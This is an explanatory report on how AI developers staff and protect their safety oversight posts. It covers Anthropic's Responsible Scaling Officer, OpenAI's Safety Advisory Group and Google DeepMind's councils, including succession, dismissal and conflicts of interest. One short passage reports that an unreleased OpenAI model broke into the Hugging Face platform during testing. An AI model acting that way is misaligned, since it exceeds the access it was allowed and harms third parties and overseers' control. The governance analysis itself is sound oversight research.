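# Key-person dependence and succession in AI developers' safety oversight roles

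## Which safety roles AI developers have created, and what powers they carry

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023 and called it the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have used these documents as a foundation for regulation. Anthropic still describes its own framework as voluntary.

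A developer that writes such a policy also decides whether it has complied, through an officer, an advisory group or a board committee. Key-person dependence is the degree to which a safeguard stops working, or works less well, when one person leaves.

Most frameworks pair levels of capability with safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The framework addresses risks that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

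Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and now relies less on fixed lists of controls. The new policy keeps capability thresholds, but its central document is a Risk Report, due every three to six months, in which the company argues that the benefits of its models justify the risks.

### Why a threshold needs someone to apply it

The thresholds are written in ordinary language, and no test gives a yes-or-no answer. OpenAI's High threshold for cyber capability, for example, includes models that automate attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", a phrase that needs interpretation. OpenAI first runs automated tests, with scores set in advance to indicate that a model may have reached the threshold. Staff report the results to an internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which can ask for deeper work such as expert attempts to misuse the model or laboratory studies. The final determination,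 in OpenAI's words, reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for Californian and European law, has nearly the same wording. OpenAI adds there that it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule the possibility out. A different reviewer could place the burden of proof differently.

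In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, saying that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. In the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, the company writes that it cannot yet say in highly specific detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows the difficulty. It counts as crossed if the company's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in pace for reasons that plausibly include automation. The wording left a gap that someone had to notice and settle: overall progress might stay flat only because AI tools were making up for a slowdown from other causes, and be far slower without them. Anthropic decided in July 2026 that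 a model does not cross the threshold in this case, and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

In the same summer, OpenAI assessed Astra, its most advanced model, and first judged that it might reach the Critical level for cyber capability. By 1 September, after more evidence and further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra meets the threshold. The 2025 framework calls for a halt to further development at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards.

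Underestimating a model's abilities can also cause harm. During testing in July, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on that model. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

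The person who judges a model also works under pressure. Williams and Freund relay Anthropic's argument that its own earlier policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. A conscientious reviewer may therefore reach a conclusion that the rest of the company would prefer to avoid, and what happens next depends on the reviewer's powers.

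### Four powers: to advise, to approve, to block and to run the work

Someone with the power to *advise* makes recommendations that others can reject. Someone with the power to *approve* must agree before a decision takes effect, and someone with the power to *block* can stop or reverse a decision that others have made. Approving and blocking are easy to confuse because either power lets an officer stop a release. But if the officer does nothing, a release that needs approval cannot go ahead, whereas one that can only be blocked does.

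People who *run the work* test the models, staff the teams and draft the reports. They have no formal say over release, but in practice they have a lot of influence because they largely determine what the decision-makers see.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) is the staff member responsible for carrying out the RSP, and the post combines approval with running the work. Anthropic lists six duties:

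- proposing updates to the policy
- approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy models
- reviewing major contracts for consistency with the policy
- overseeing implementation, including whether the work has enough resources
- receiving and addressing reports of noncompliance
- making judgment calls on what the policy means and how it applies

The RSO and the chief executive must both give final approval to each Risk Report and to the plans that follow from it. Anthropic does not set out a rule for resolving disagreements between them. The text could mean that both must agree, in which case the RSO can stop a release by withholding consent, or that the chief executive's view prevails in a dispute, in which case the RSO's approval is closer to advice.

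The pair cannot decide alone when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk (the argument that its models add relatively little to the danger that other developers' models already pose). The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), an independent body of trustees with powers over Anthropic's board, must then also approve the Risk Report. The LTBT also approves the choice of outside reviewers and can request an outside review.

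OpenAI separates advising from deciding more sharply. SAG reviews the evidence on each model the framework covers, judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, and sends a recommendation to the chief executive or the chief executive's designee, who makes all final decisions. OpenAI says that SAG cannot "filibuster", and management may decide without its participation. SAG does have final say on some narrower matters. It approves the threat models (accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm) and decides whether ambiguous cases fall under the framework.

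OpenAI's board holds the power to block decisions, and it can also reverse them or order a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), now a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, can review decisions and demand reports.

These arrangements may be changing. Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because it no longer suited the systems the company was building. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review that a model must pass to move from research to internal use and then to outside release. According to the post, OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with SAG. That is looser than the 2025 framework, under which SAG reviews every deployment in scope, but the post is a public explainer and does not by itself amend the framework.

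The Head of Preparedness, the OpenAI post responsible for executing the Preparedness Framework, is at the running end of the scale. The December 2023 version set up a dedicated Preparedness team alongside SAG, according to the entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in AGORA, a database of AI governance documents. The 2025 version does not mention a Head of Preparedness, only a "safety organization leader" with whom SAG works. The *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the title once, in a list of people and bodies who may propose updates.

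So a prominent post carries almost no written power, and OpenAI can rearrange the work beneath it without changing either document's rules on who decides. In August 2026, OpenAI disputed a Financial Times report that it had disbanded the Preparedness team. It said that its research leads for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risk, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

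Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, relies on councils. Dragan, Shah and colleagues (April 2025) described two of them in *Taking a responsible path to AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. The AGI Safety Council, led by the co-founder Shane Legg, recommends safety measures. The Responsibility and Safety Council evaluates research and projects against the company's AI principles and advises the teams. Dragan, Shah and colleagues do not mention either council having the power to approve or block work.

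Set against the four powers, the main roles at the three developers compare as follows.

| Developer and role | Advise | Approve | Block | Run the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes; proposes policy changes with the chief executive | Yes, with the chief executive | Only by withholding approval; no rule for a split with the chief executive | Yes |
| Anthropic: Long-Term Benefit Trust | Yes, on policy changes | Outside reviewers; also, with the board, Risk Reports that lean on marginal risk | Only by withholding those approvals | No |
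| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | Yes, on safeguards and deployment | Threat models only | No | Oversees it |
| OpenAI: Head of Preparedness | May propose updates to the Frontier Governance Framework | No written power | No written power | Yes; post absent from the 2025 Preparedness Framework |
| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee and board | Oversight of management's decisions | No routine approval | Yes; the board can reverse a decision | No |
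| Google DeepMind: AGI Safety Council (April 2025) | Yes | None described | None described | Analyses risks and best practices |
| Google DeepMind: Responsibility and Safety Council (April 2025) | Yes | None described | None described | Evaluates projects against AI principles |

The RSO is the only individual officer in the table with a written role in approving a release. This makes the post stronger than its counterparts, and it also makes more depend on who holds it.

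### What leaves with the person

A role-based safeguard is a check that a written rule assigns to a post or body, whoever fills it. A person-dependent safeguard is a check that works because of one person's knowledge, standing or conviction.

A developer's only safety officer, who has been in the job for three years and has twice held back a release, could resign three weeks before the next launch.

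Suppose she worked under a detailed charter. It requires the officer's signature for every release and requires the testing team to send the officer its raw results. It also names a deputy who takes over on the day the post becomes vacant, and it requires the officer to keep a log of past rulings with reasons. The deputy finds in the log that last year the former officer counted a model as over the cyber threshold even though a human had picked its targets. The new model behaves in much the same way, so the deputy asks for stronger safeguards and the launch slips by a month. The company has lost something, since the deputy may be less expert than she was or easier to persuade, but the check still operates.

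The same officer could have built the same record without a charter. Researchers would have brought her their results because they respected her, and the chief executive would have delayed those two releases because he trusted her. After she left, the results would sit in a shared folder that nobody had a duty to read, and the model would ship on schedule without anyone breaking a rule.

A month earlier, an outsider comparing the two companies would have seen the same officer and the same two delayed releases. Her departure showed that key-person dependence was low in one company and high in the other.

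Real posts mix the two kinds of safeguard. The RSO's duty to approve deployment decisions is role-based, so it passes intact to the next holder. The duty to make judgment calls also passes on, but any reasoning behind earlier calls is lost unless someone wrote it down or stayed to explain it. When a threshold is as open to interpretation as the one for automated research, that reasoning is a large part of the safeguard.

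Tenure matters because developers intend these frameworks to last for years. When announcing version 3.0 in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) noted that it had had an RSP for more than two years, and the policy had reached its ninth published version by July. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* records that Jared Kaplan had succeeded Sam McCandlish as RSO by October 2024, about thirteen months after the first version. At OpenAI, people have often held the preparedness post for only months. The Preparedness Framework was more than two years old when OpenAI appointed Dylan Scandinaro to the post in February 2026 (The Decoder, *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*).

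## Who appoints safety officers and who can remove them

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no rule for appointing or removing the Responsible Scaling Officer, although Anthropic has revised the policy eight times and changed the officer at least once. At OpenAI, the chief executive can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice without removing any of its members.

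### What the RSO's charter leaves out

The governance section of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) begins with a promise to maintain the post of RSO, "a designated member of staff" whose duties include, but are not limited to, the six listed earlier. It does not specify who designates the officer, how long the appointment lasts, or who may end it and on what grounds. The next seven clauses, on the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), transparency inside the company, reports of noncompliance, employee agreements, internal review, an outside compliance review and changes to the policy, do not specify these terms either, and none requires Anthropic to tell its board when a new person takes the post.

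Ordinary corporate practice, rather than the policy, probably determines who appoints and removes the RSO. The RSO is an employee, and in most companies the chief executive hires and dismisses senior staff, sometimes after consulting the board. An employment contract or a board resolution could give the officer more protection, but outsiders cannot rely on a document they have not seen. The policy itself does not stop the chief executive from replacing the RSO, who is the only other person whose approval a Risk Report normally needs.

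Anthropic wrote much stricter terms for the outsiders who review its Risk Reports. The reviewing organisation, the individuals who carry out the review and everyone above them in their reporting line must have no financial interest in Anthropic. Those individuals and their superiors also must not have a family tie, a romantic relationship or a shared home with anyone at the company. Anthropic wants reviewers whose incentives make them candid, and it says that a team that depends entirely on continued work with Anthropic and similar companies, for example, would be unsuitable.

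No Anthropic employee, including the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), could meet the policy's tests of independence for reviewers, but the policy offers no substitute, such as a fixed term or a board vote on dismissal. It is odd that it sets detailed tests for reviewers, who only comment on a report, and none for the RSO, who helps decide what happens next.

### What would follow a dismissal

An RSO might refuse to approve a Risk Report, and the chief executive might then replace her with someone who approves the same report within days. Several clauses would make this awkward, but none clearly forbids it.

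Anthropic promises to protect staff from retaliation when they report potential noncompliance. The promise would presumably cover a safety officer who filed such a report. But a refusal to approve is not a report of noncompliance, and because the policy has no rule on dismissal, it is unclear what breach an officer could report if she were dismissed for refusing.

The RSP requires that at least one of the people who can receive a complaint about the RSO's own conduct be a board member, but it has no matching rule for complaints about the chief executive. Staff can take complaints to the RSO or to at least one executive who does not report to the RSO, and Anthropic expanded these reporting channels in a separate internal policy issued in February 2026. The board also receives quarterly updates on all reports, and prompt notice of any that Anthropic substantiates and considers a material safety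 risk.

A dismissed officer could speak publicly. Anthropic has committed not to impose non-disparagement terms that would discourage current or former employees from raising safety concerns, although confidentiality duties might still limit what she could reveal. Her former colleagues could also base concerns on the Risk Report, since at least 200 employees receive the full version and all staff with regular clearance receive a lightly redacted one. The board and the LTBT receive the report with the internal feedback on it, so they could see whether her successor had approved something the company's own experts had criticised.

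The annual outside review would probably be of little help, because it covers whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, not the substance of its decisions. A report follows the procedure if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) approve it, even if the RSO was appointed that week.

All of this protects the officer by making a dismissal visible. A chief executive who expects employees, directors and journalists to react badly may decide against it, but no written rule stops one who does not care about the reaction or can present the change as routine.

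### How the charter changed between 2023 and 2026

The changelog at the back of the policy shows where Anthropic has put its effort.

| Version | Changes to the RSO's post | Changes to the checks around it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | First version of the policy | First version of the policy |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Wider duties | Internal critique and outside expert input on assessments |
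| 2.1 and 2.2 (March and May 2025) | None listed | None listed |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Final approval, with the chief executive, of the new Risk Reports | Board and LTBT approval where marginal risk is important to the case |
| 3.1 (2 April 2026) | None listed | Revised use of internal feedback on Risk Reports |
| 3.2 (29 April 2026) | None listed | LTBT can request outside review, approves the reviewers and receives regular briefings |
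| 3.3 (May 2026) | None listed | None listed |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | None listed | Full Risk Reports go to at least 200 employees, no longer to all regular-clearance staff |

No entry covers the officer's appointment, term or dismissal. Anthropic has expanded the officer's duties and involved more people in the officer's work, but it has recorded no change that makes the officer harder to remove.

The April 2026 additions come closest to a remedy. If a pliable new RSO approved a weak report, the trustees could now send it to outside experts on their own initiative, and management could not pick those experts without the trustees' consent. This makes the safeguard less dependent on one person, but it does not necessarily stop a release. The chief executive and the RSO share their decision with the board and the LTBT after making it. Reviewers receive the report within a week of its submission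 to those two bodies, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. The company does not yet require outside reviews to be finished before the board and the LTBT consider a report, though it hopes they will be and may require this later.

The standard that the officer applies has also changed, though less visibly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) presented the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. Since version 3.0, the central question has been whether the models' benefits justify their risks. Under the old wording, an officer who refused approval could point to a missing safeguard, and dismissing her for it would have looked like a breach of the commitment. A refusal now is a disagreement about how to weigh benefits against risks, which a chief executive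 can more easily attribute to poor judgment.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the new version's central principle is trust, since it is built on flexibility and Anthropic can change it at any time. But among the few commitments that seem to matter, he included the points at which executives, the board and the LTBT can veto big advances in capability. If both judgments are right, who holds those vetoes matters more than it did under a stricter text.

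Anthropic could add job protection for the RSO by amending the policy. The chief executive and the RSO propose amendments, and the board approves them in consultation with the LTBT. A rule limiting the chief executive's power over the RSO would therefore normally need the chief executive's sponsorship, although the text does not bar directors from asking for one. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, citing TechCrunch, reported that in November 2026 the company was considering another revision, meant to preserve human control over the development of frontier models.

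### What the board and the Trust can do for the officer

The LTBT is the body most independent of management, but it is several steps away from the RSO. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October ahead of a stock-market listing, describes the trustees as financially disinterested. They can generally elect and remove the "Class T" directors, who make up a majority of the board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the prospectus does not describe a power to dismiss the chief executive directly.

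To save an RSO's job, the trustees would have to persuade or replace the directors, who would then have to overrule or replace the chief executive. A dismissal, meanwhile, can take effect in a day. The trustees' power could still deter a dismissal, since a chief executive who expects a confrontation with the board has a reason to avoid one. But replacing directors over a single personnel decision would be a drastic step, and trustees may hesitate to take it.

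The Trust's majority on Anthropic's board is conditional. Rohan Sharma's *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (2026) notes that one of the seats has extra approval requirements. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a weaker source because it is an aggregator's summary, the Trust elects three directors and the other shareholders elect three. The summary also says that the Trust nominates a seventh, but can neither appoint nor remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. A Reuters report in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that Anthropic is putting Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on this committee.

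If that account is right, the trustees can count on three of seven votes in a dispute with the chief executive, and the deciding vote may belong to someone his sister helped approve. The seven co-founders will also hold 50.1% of the votes for the directors the Trust does not elect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

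Outside shareholders have little leverage over the Trust. To enforce the trust agreement in court, an investor or group must have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and must keep that stake throughout the case, according to Sharma. Most shareholders can't meet these conditions, though they may have other remedies.

The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Such a committee could approve the RSO's appointment and dismissal, but the RSP does not mention this one and assigns the board's duties to the board as a whole.

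Removing the RSO would gain the chief executive less when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, because the board and the LTBT must then approve too, and a new RSO cannot give those approvals. But someone must first decide that the case does rely on marginal risk, and the RSO's duties include such judgments. A successor could conclude that the case stands without the marginal-risk argument, and the extra approvals would then no longer be required. Sharma advises investors to ask who makes sure that the company obtains the required approvals before it proceeds.

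Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a Risk Report is "significantly redacted" and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research. A question about how to interpret this rule arose in November 2026. On 9 November, Anthropic judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing from the next day in which the company announced that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models".

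On a strict reading, the duty to obtain a review has not begun, because no released model is "highly capable" yet. On a looser reading, Anthropic should act as if the duty applies, because it has declared the threshold met. The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) decides such questions, and because both readings are defensible, a different officer could easily choose the other one.

The other half of the test, whether a report is significantly redacted, depends much less on the RSO. This is decided "in the judgment of the RSO, CEO, Board, or LTBT". As worded, any one of the four can make that finding, so replacing the RSO would not stop the other three from making it.

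### OpenAI's advisers and the power to overrule them

Job security matters less for members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) than for Anthropic's RSO. OpenAI's chief executive can reject the SAG's advice, so he does not need to remove members who object. If the RSO refuses to approve a report, Anthropic's chief executive has to deal with that somehow.

Control over SAG's membership would still be valuable, because whoever changed the membership could change the group's few binding rulings. These rulings concern threat models and which ambiguous cases the framework covers. If SAG places a system outside the framework, that system never reaches the stage where SAG would make a recommendation on safeguards.

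The other reason is that the board and its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can use their powers best when a disagreement is visible. If SAG advises against a release and the chief executive goes ahead, the committee can ask him why. But if he has filled SAG with people who seldom object, there may be no disagreement to ask about. The board could still reverse the release, but it would first have to discover the problem itself.

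The board's power also covers OpenAI's actions more than its staffing. If a critic were removed from the group and a launch went ahead as a result, reversing the launch would not reinstate the critic. The Head of Preparedness, a post the 2025 framework does not mention, is even more exposed to removal.

OpenAI's rewrite of the framework may change these rules. The looser wording on SAG's reviews in OpenAI's November explainer suggests that management could weaken a group by bringing it fewer decisions, without changing its membership.

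### Why a removable officer has a weak veto

The objection to Anthropic's arrangement is that the strength of an officer's veto depends on how well the officer is protected from dismissal. If the chief executive can dismiss the officer, the officer can delay a release only until the chief executive would rather dismiss them than wait.

A little arithmetic makes this more precise. Let *D* be the cost of the delay that the officer demands, *K* the cost of dismissing her (resignations, bad press, angry directors) and *q* the probability that her successor will approve the release. A chief executive who looks only at these costs gains from dismissal when

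*q* × *D* > *K*.

Suppose that dismissing a safety officer would hurt the company as much as a four-week delay, and that her successor is 80% likely to approve the release. The company then gains by dismissing her if she demands a delay of more than five weeks, since 0.8 × 5 = 4. If she believes the model needs twelve more weeks of work but understands her position, she might ask for only five, get them, and keep her job. Outsiders would see that she asked for a delay and received it, but not that the model shipped seven weeks earlier than she thought safe.

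If nobody has ever overruled or dismissed a safety officer, that is only weak evidence that the officer has real power. The officer may have learned what not to ask for, or the chief executive may have avoided conflict by appointing someone with similar views.

The calculation leaves out motives that could change the result. Some officers would rather lose the job than approve a release they consider dangerous, and their refusal would at least be informative. Some chief executives want to be stopped when they are wrong, so they would hardly mind a justified delay and would not try to evade it. The concern is other chief executives, or the same ones in a worse year. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test of Anthropic's mission to come when the public benefit becomes costly, which here means when *D* is large.

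A different remedy applies to each of the three quantities. Requiring the board's consent to a dismissal raises *K*. Letting someone other than the chief executive choose the successor lowers *q*. Sharma's advice that companies "fund the pause" addresses *D*. He recommends that before a launch is approved, the finance chief model a 90-day delay, including its effects on computing bills, customer obligations and pay, so that using the safeguard does not set off a financial crisis. He also wants companies to record who is responsible for any override, and the reasons for it, before the release, so that the chief executive cannot "proceed first and explain later".

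### The case for an officer the chief executive trusts

There is a serious argument for letting the chief executive choose the safety officer, even if this makes the officer less independent. A safety officer needs to hear about problems early, while plans can still change, and needs staff and computing power to investigate them. A chief executive will share more with someone he chose and trusts. An officer imposed on him might be impossible to fire but also be the last to hear about problems.

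Anthropic's policy only partly supports the reply, because it entitles the officer to a good deal of information. The Responsible Scaling Officer receives each Risk Report with the internal feedback and any outside feedback, and also reviews contracts and hears reports of noncompliance. Outsiders get substantial access too. The Long-Term Benefit Trust receives regular briefings on training, test results and safeguards, and outside reviewers see nearly complete reports, with cuts only for legal reasons. A company can therefore grant much of the access in writing, without first requiring anyone's trust.

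Trust matters more between Risk Reports. Anthropic can start using a new model internally and explain in the next report how it made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable. The RSO approves "relevant" development and deployment decisions, but the policy does not define which ones are relevant. An RSO who attends the right meetings will hear of a plan before anyone has decided whether it needs the RSO's approval.

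The RSO depends on trust even more for resources. The officer oversees whether the work has enough of them, but the policy gives the post no budget or staff of its own. On 30 November 2026 the chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that Anthropic would postpone training its next frontier model from November to January and move more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. A chief executive can do this much for safety when he wants to, and an officer he listens to may be able to persuade him. We cannot tell from this episode whether an officer could have forced the same delay on an unwilling chief executive.

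The reply is a good argument for giving the chief executive a say in who becomes RSO, but a much weaker one for letting him remove the RSO on his own. A company could have him nominate the officer and require the board's consent to dismiss her. European data-protection law and bank regulation already restrict the dismissal of comparable officers. However, if the chief executive loses trust in the officer after her appointment and can't remove her on his own, he may stop telling her things.

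If an executive withholds information from a safety officer, the effect depends on whether he needs her approval. If a release requires it, she can refuse until she gets the information, so shutting her out only prolongs the delay. If she only advises, as members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) do on most questions, he can proceed without her. Protection from dismissal would therefore help Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) more than OpenAI's advisers, provided that releases do require the RSO's approval, which Anthropic's wording leaves unclear.

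## When the safety officer also holds an executive post

A company can make its safety officer hard to dismiss or leave uninformed by choosing someone who already runs part of the business. Both people Anthropic has named as Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) were co-founders and senior technical executives. In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under a vice president who is also responsible for research. These are combined posts, in which one person holds both a safety oversight role and an executive, research or product role.

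### What changes when one person has both jobs

Suppose the head of research at an AI company has promised a new model by March, and she is also the safety officer. In February, tests of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks give unclear results, and better tests would take six weeks. If she asks for the six weeks, she will miss her own deadline, and her budget and standing may depend on meeting it, whereas a separate safety officer would lose little by asking. Because the results are unclear, there are respectable arguments for going ahead, and even if she is honest, she has more reason than a separate officer would to find them convincing.

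On the other hand, she has known about the model for much longer. In October she could see that the planned training would probably make it better at hacking, and she could easily have changed the plan. A separate officer might not have heard of the problem until the February results, when the only choices left were to release the model, restrict it or wait.

The safety officer would also be reviewing her own work. She approved the training plan, decided how many people would work on the tests, and perhaps told the chief executive in October that the model would be safe. If she finds in February that it is too dangerous, she has to accept that her earlier judgment was wrong.

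A separate officer can make the opposite mistake and ask for too many delays if he loses nothing by them. A chief executive who suspects this will start to take his requests less seriously. When the head of research asks to delay her own model, people are more likely to believe her because everyone can see that she loses something by it.

How much the conflict of interest matters also depends on the question the officer has to answer. Under the old test in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the officer had to judge whether required safeguards were in place, and colleagues could check the answer. Under the new test, she has to judge whether the benefits justify the risks. An executive is well placed to know the benefits, but many of them are the results of her own work.

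### The officers Anthropic has named

Sam McCandlish, RSO during the policy's first year, was also Anthropic's chief technology officer. When Anthropic later hired a new chief technology officer, it made McCandlish chief architect and said he would continue to lead pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model acquires most of its knowledge. If he already led pretraining while he was RSO, he was helping to judge models that his own team had built.

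Anthropic reviewed that first year in October 2024 and listed four areas where it had not met the full letter of the policy. One round of tests finished three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. In one domain, the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy specified. The company had also replaced some placeholder tasks without updating the policy, though one reading of the text required an update. It judged that none of this had posed more than minimal risk, and concluded that it needed to track compliance better.

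These are small lapses, and Anthropic disclosed them itself. An officer with another demanding job might miss such things, though a full-time officer at a fast-growing company might have missed them too. Anthropic responded to the late tests and the missing margin partly by relaxing the rule, doubling the interval between tests to six months and dropping the specific margin. Both changes may have been sensible, but when the people bound by a rule also help rewrite it, outsiders can't easily tell whether they changed it for good reasons or for convenience.

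Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, succeeded McCandlish in October 2024. Anthropic announced the change alongside the second version of the policy. In an advertisement titled *Head of Responsible Scaling*, the company also sought a full-time manager to lead the team responsible for capability tests, safety measures, policy drafting and risk management, and to make recommendations to leadership.

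This division of work is reasonable because the executive has the authority to refuse a release and the manager has time to notice problems. But the manager can only make recommendations, so the decision stays with the executive, who also has other targets to meet.

It is unclear whether Anthropic ever filled the job. Fortune (2025) reported in February that Holden Karnofsky, the husband of Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, was working on the RSP. Anthropic gave his title only as "a member of the technical staff" and said he reported to Kaplan.

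Kaplan is probably still the RSO, but the evidence is indirect. The July 2026 policy describes the post without naming its holder. Mowshowitz, writing about version 3.0 of the policy in February 2026, listed the chief science officer among those who can veto big advances in capability, which makes sense only if that officer is the RSO. In October 2026, Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders who own more shares than CEO* still gave Kaplan's title as chief science officer.

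Kaplan is far better protected from dismissal than an ordinary employee in the same post would be. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* lists him among the seven co-founders who will together hold a majority in most shareholder votes. Dismissing him for refusing to approve a model would be a public break between founders. In this respect the combined post is better than a separate one, because a chief executive can't easily replace a safety officer who is also a founder.

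The same position gives him a large stake in the outcome. Mint puts his holding at about 242.4 million shares, slightly more than the chief executive's. A long delay or a disaster could reduce their value, but only the delay is certain. An outside reviewer of Anthropic's Risk Reports could not hold any shares in the company.

Combining the posts also affects staff who want to report a breach of the policy to an executive outside the RSO's reporting line, as Anthropic allows. If the RSO had only a small compliance team, almost every executive would be outside that line. A chief science officer may have many researchers and managers under him, so a researcher worried about a training run could have the RSO as her boss's boss. She would then have a much greater need to report to someone outside his line.

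In 2024, a reader responding to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* objected that without tests specified in advance, safeguards depended on "the personal judgment of Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan".

### Kaplan and the pause commitment

The original RSP required Anthropic "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it progressed faster than it could follow the safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0 removed the requirement in February 2026, and Kaplan defended the change in a TIME interview quoted by Futurism. He said the company felt that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

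Anthropic did not give up pausing altogether. It still promises to delay development in two situations that involve "highly capable" models, meaning those past its threshold for automated AI research:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
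- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. It will then delay until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs.

In April 2026 Anthropic added that it remains free to pause in any other circumstances. Pausing used to be a duty but is now mostly a choice, so the safeguard depends more on the people who decide. Even the remaining promises depend on judgments about how far ahead the company is. A chief science officer probably knows more about this than anyone else in the company, but if he concludes that Anthropic has a clear lead, he may have to delay his own research.

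The interview looks bad for the combined post because the officer responsible for carrying out the policy publicly argued for removing its strictest rule, and he gave a competitive reason. It is easy to suspect that he put his priorities as chief science officer ahead of his duties as RSO.

The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a full-time safety officer might have said the same. The RSO's written duties include proposing updates to the policy, so explaining an update is part of the job. Anthropic's policy document also defends the change on safety grounds, arguing that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) adds that the company had found its thresholds far more ambiguous than expected, and that some of the safeguards it might later need could be impossible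 for one company to build. It cites a report in which the research organisation RAND called the highest of its own security standards "currently not possible".

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who, like Kaplan, preferred flexibility to "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

By a rough calculation, the interview should change an outsider's view only slightly. Suppose she thinks Kaplan is equally likely to do the RSO's job mainly as an executive or mainly as a safety officer. She expects someone with an executive's priorities to defend the change 90% of the time, and someone with a safety officer's priorities to defend it 60% of the time. After the interview, she should put the chance that he acts mainly as an executive at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%, up from 50%. A reader who thinks no sincere safety officer could have supported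 the change will move much further, but that reader already disagrees with Anthropic about the policy itself.

Kaplan's record also includes a more cautious decision. In May 2025, seven months after he became RSO, Anthropic activated stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, which mainly guard against models helping with chemical and biological weapons. The company says it applied the safeguards as a precaution when it was unsure whether a model had passed a threshold. It also says it could do this at "reasonable costs". Even an officer with a conflict of interest could easily accept those costs, so the decision is weak evidence of what Kaplan would do if the safeguards were expensive.

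The interview does reveal a gap in the process for changing the policy. When the RSO is also a founding executive, both people who propose changes share responsibility for the company's competitive position, and nobody at that stage has the job of arguing for the old rule. News coverage made this harder to notice. Futurism and PC Gamer introduced Kaplan as the chief science officer, and Semafor called him "one executive", so few readers would have realised he was responsible for carrying out the policy.

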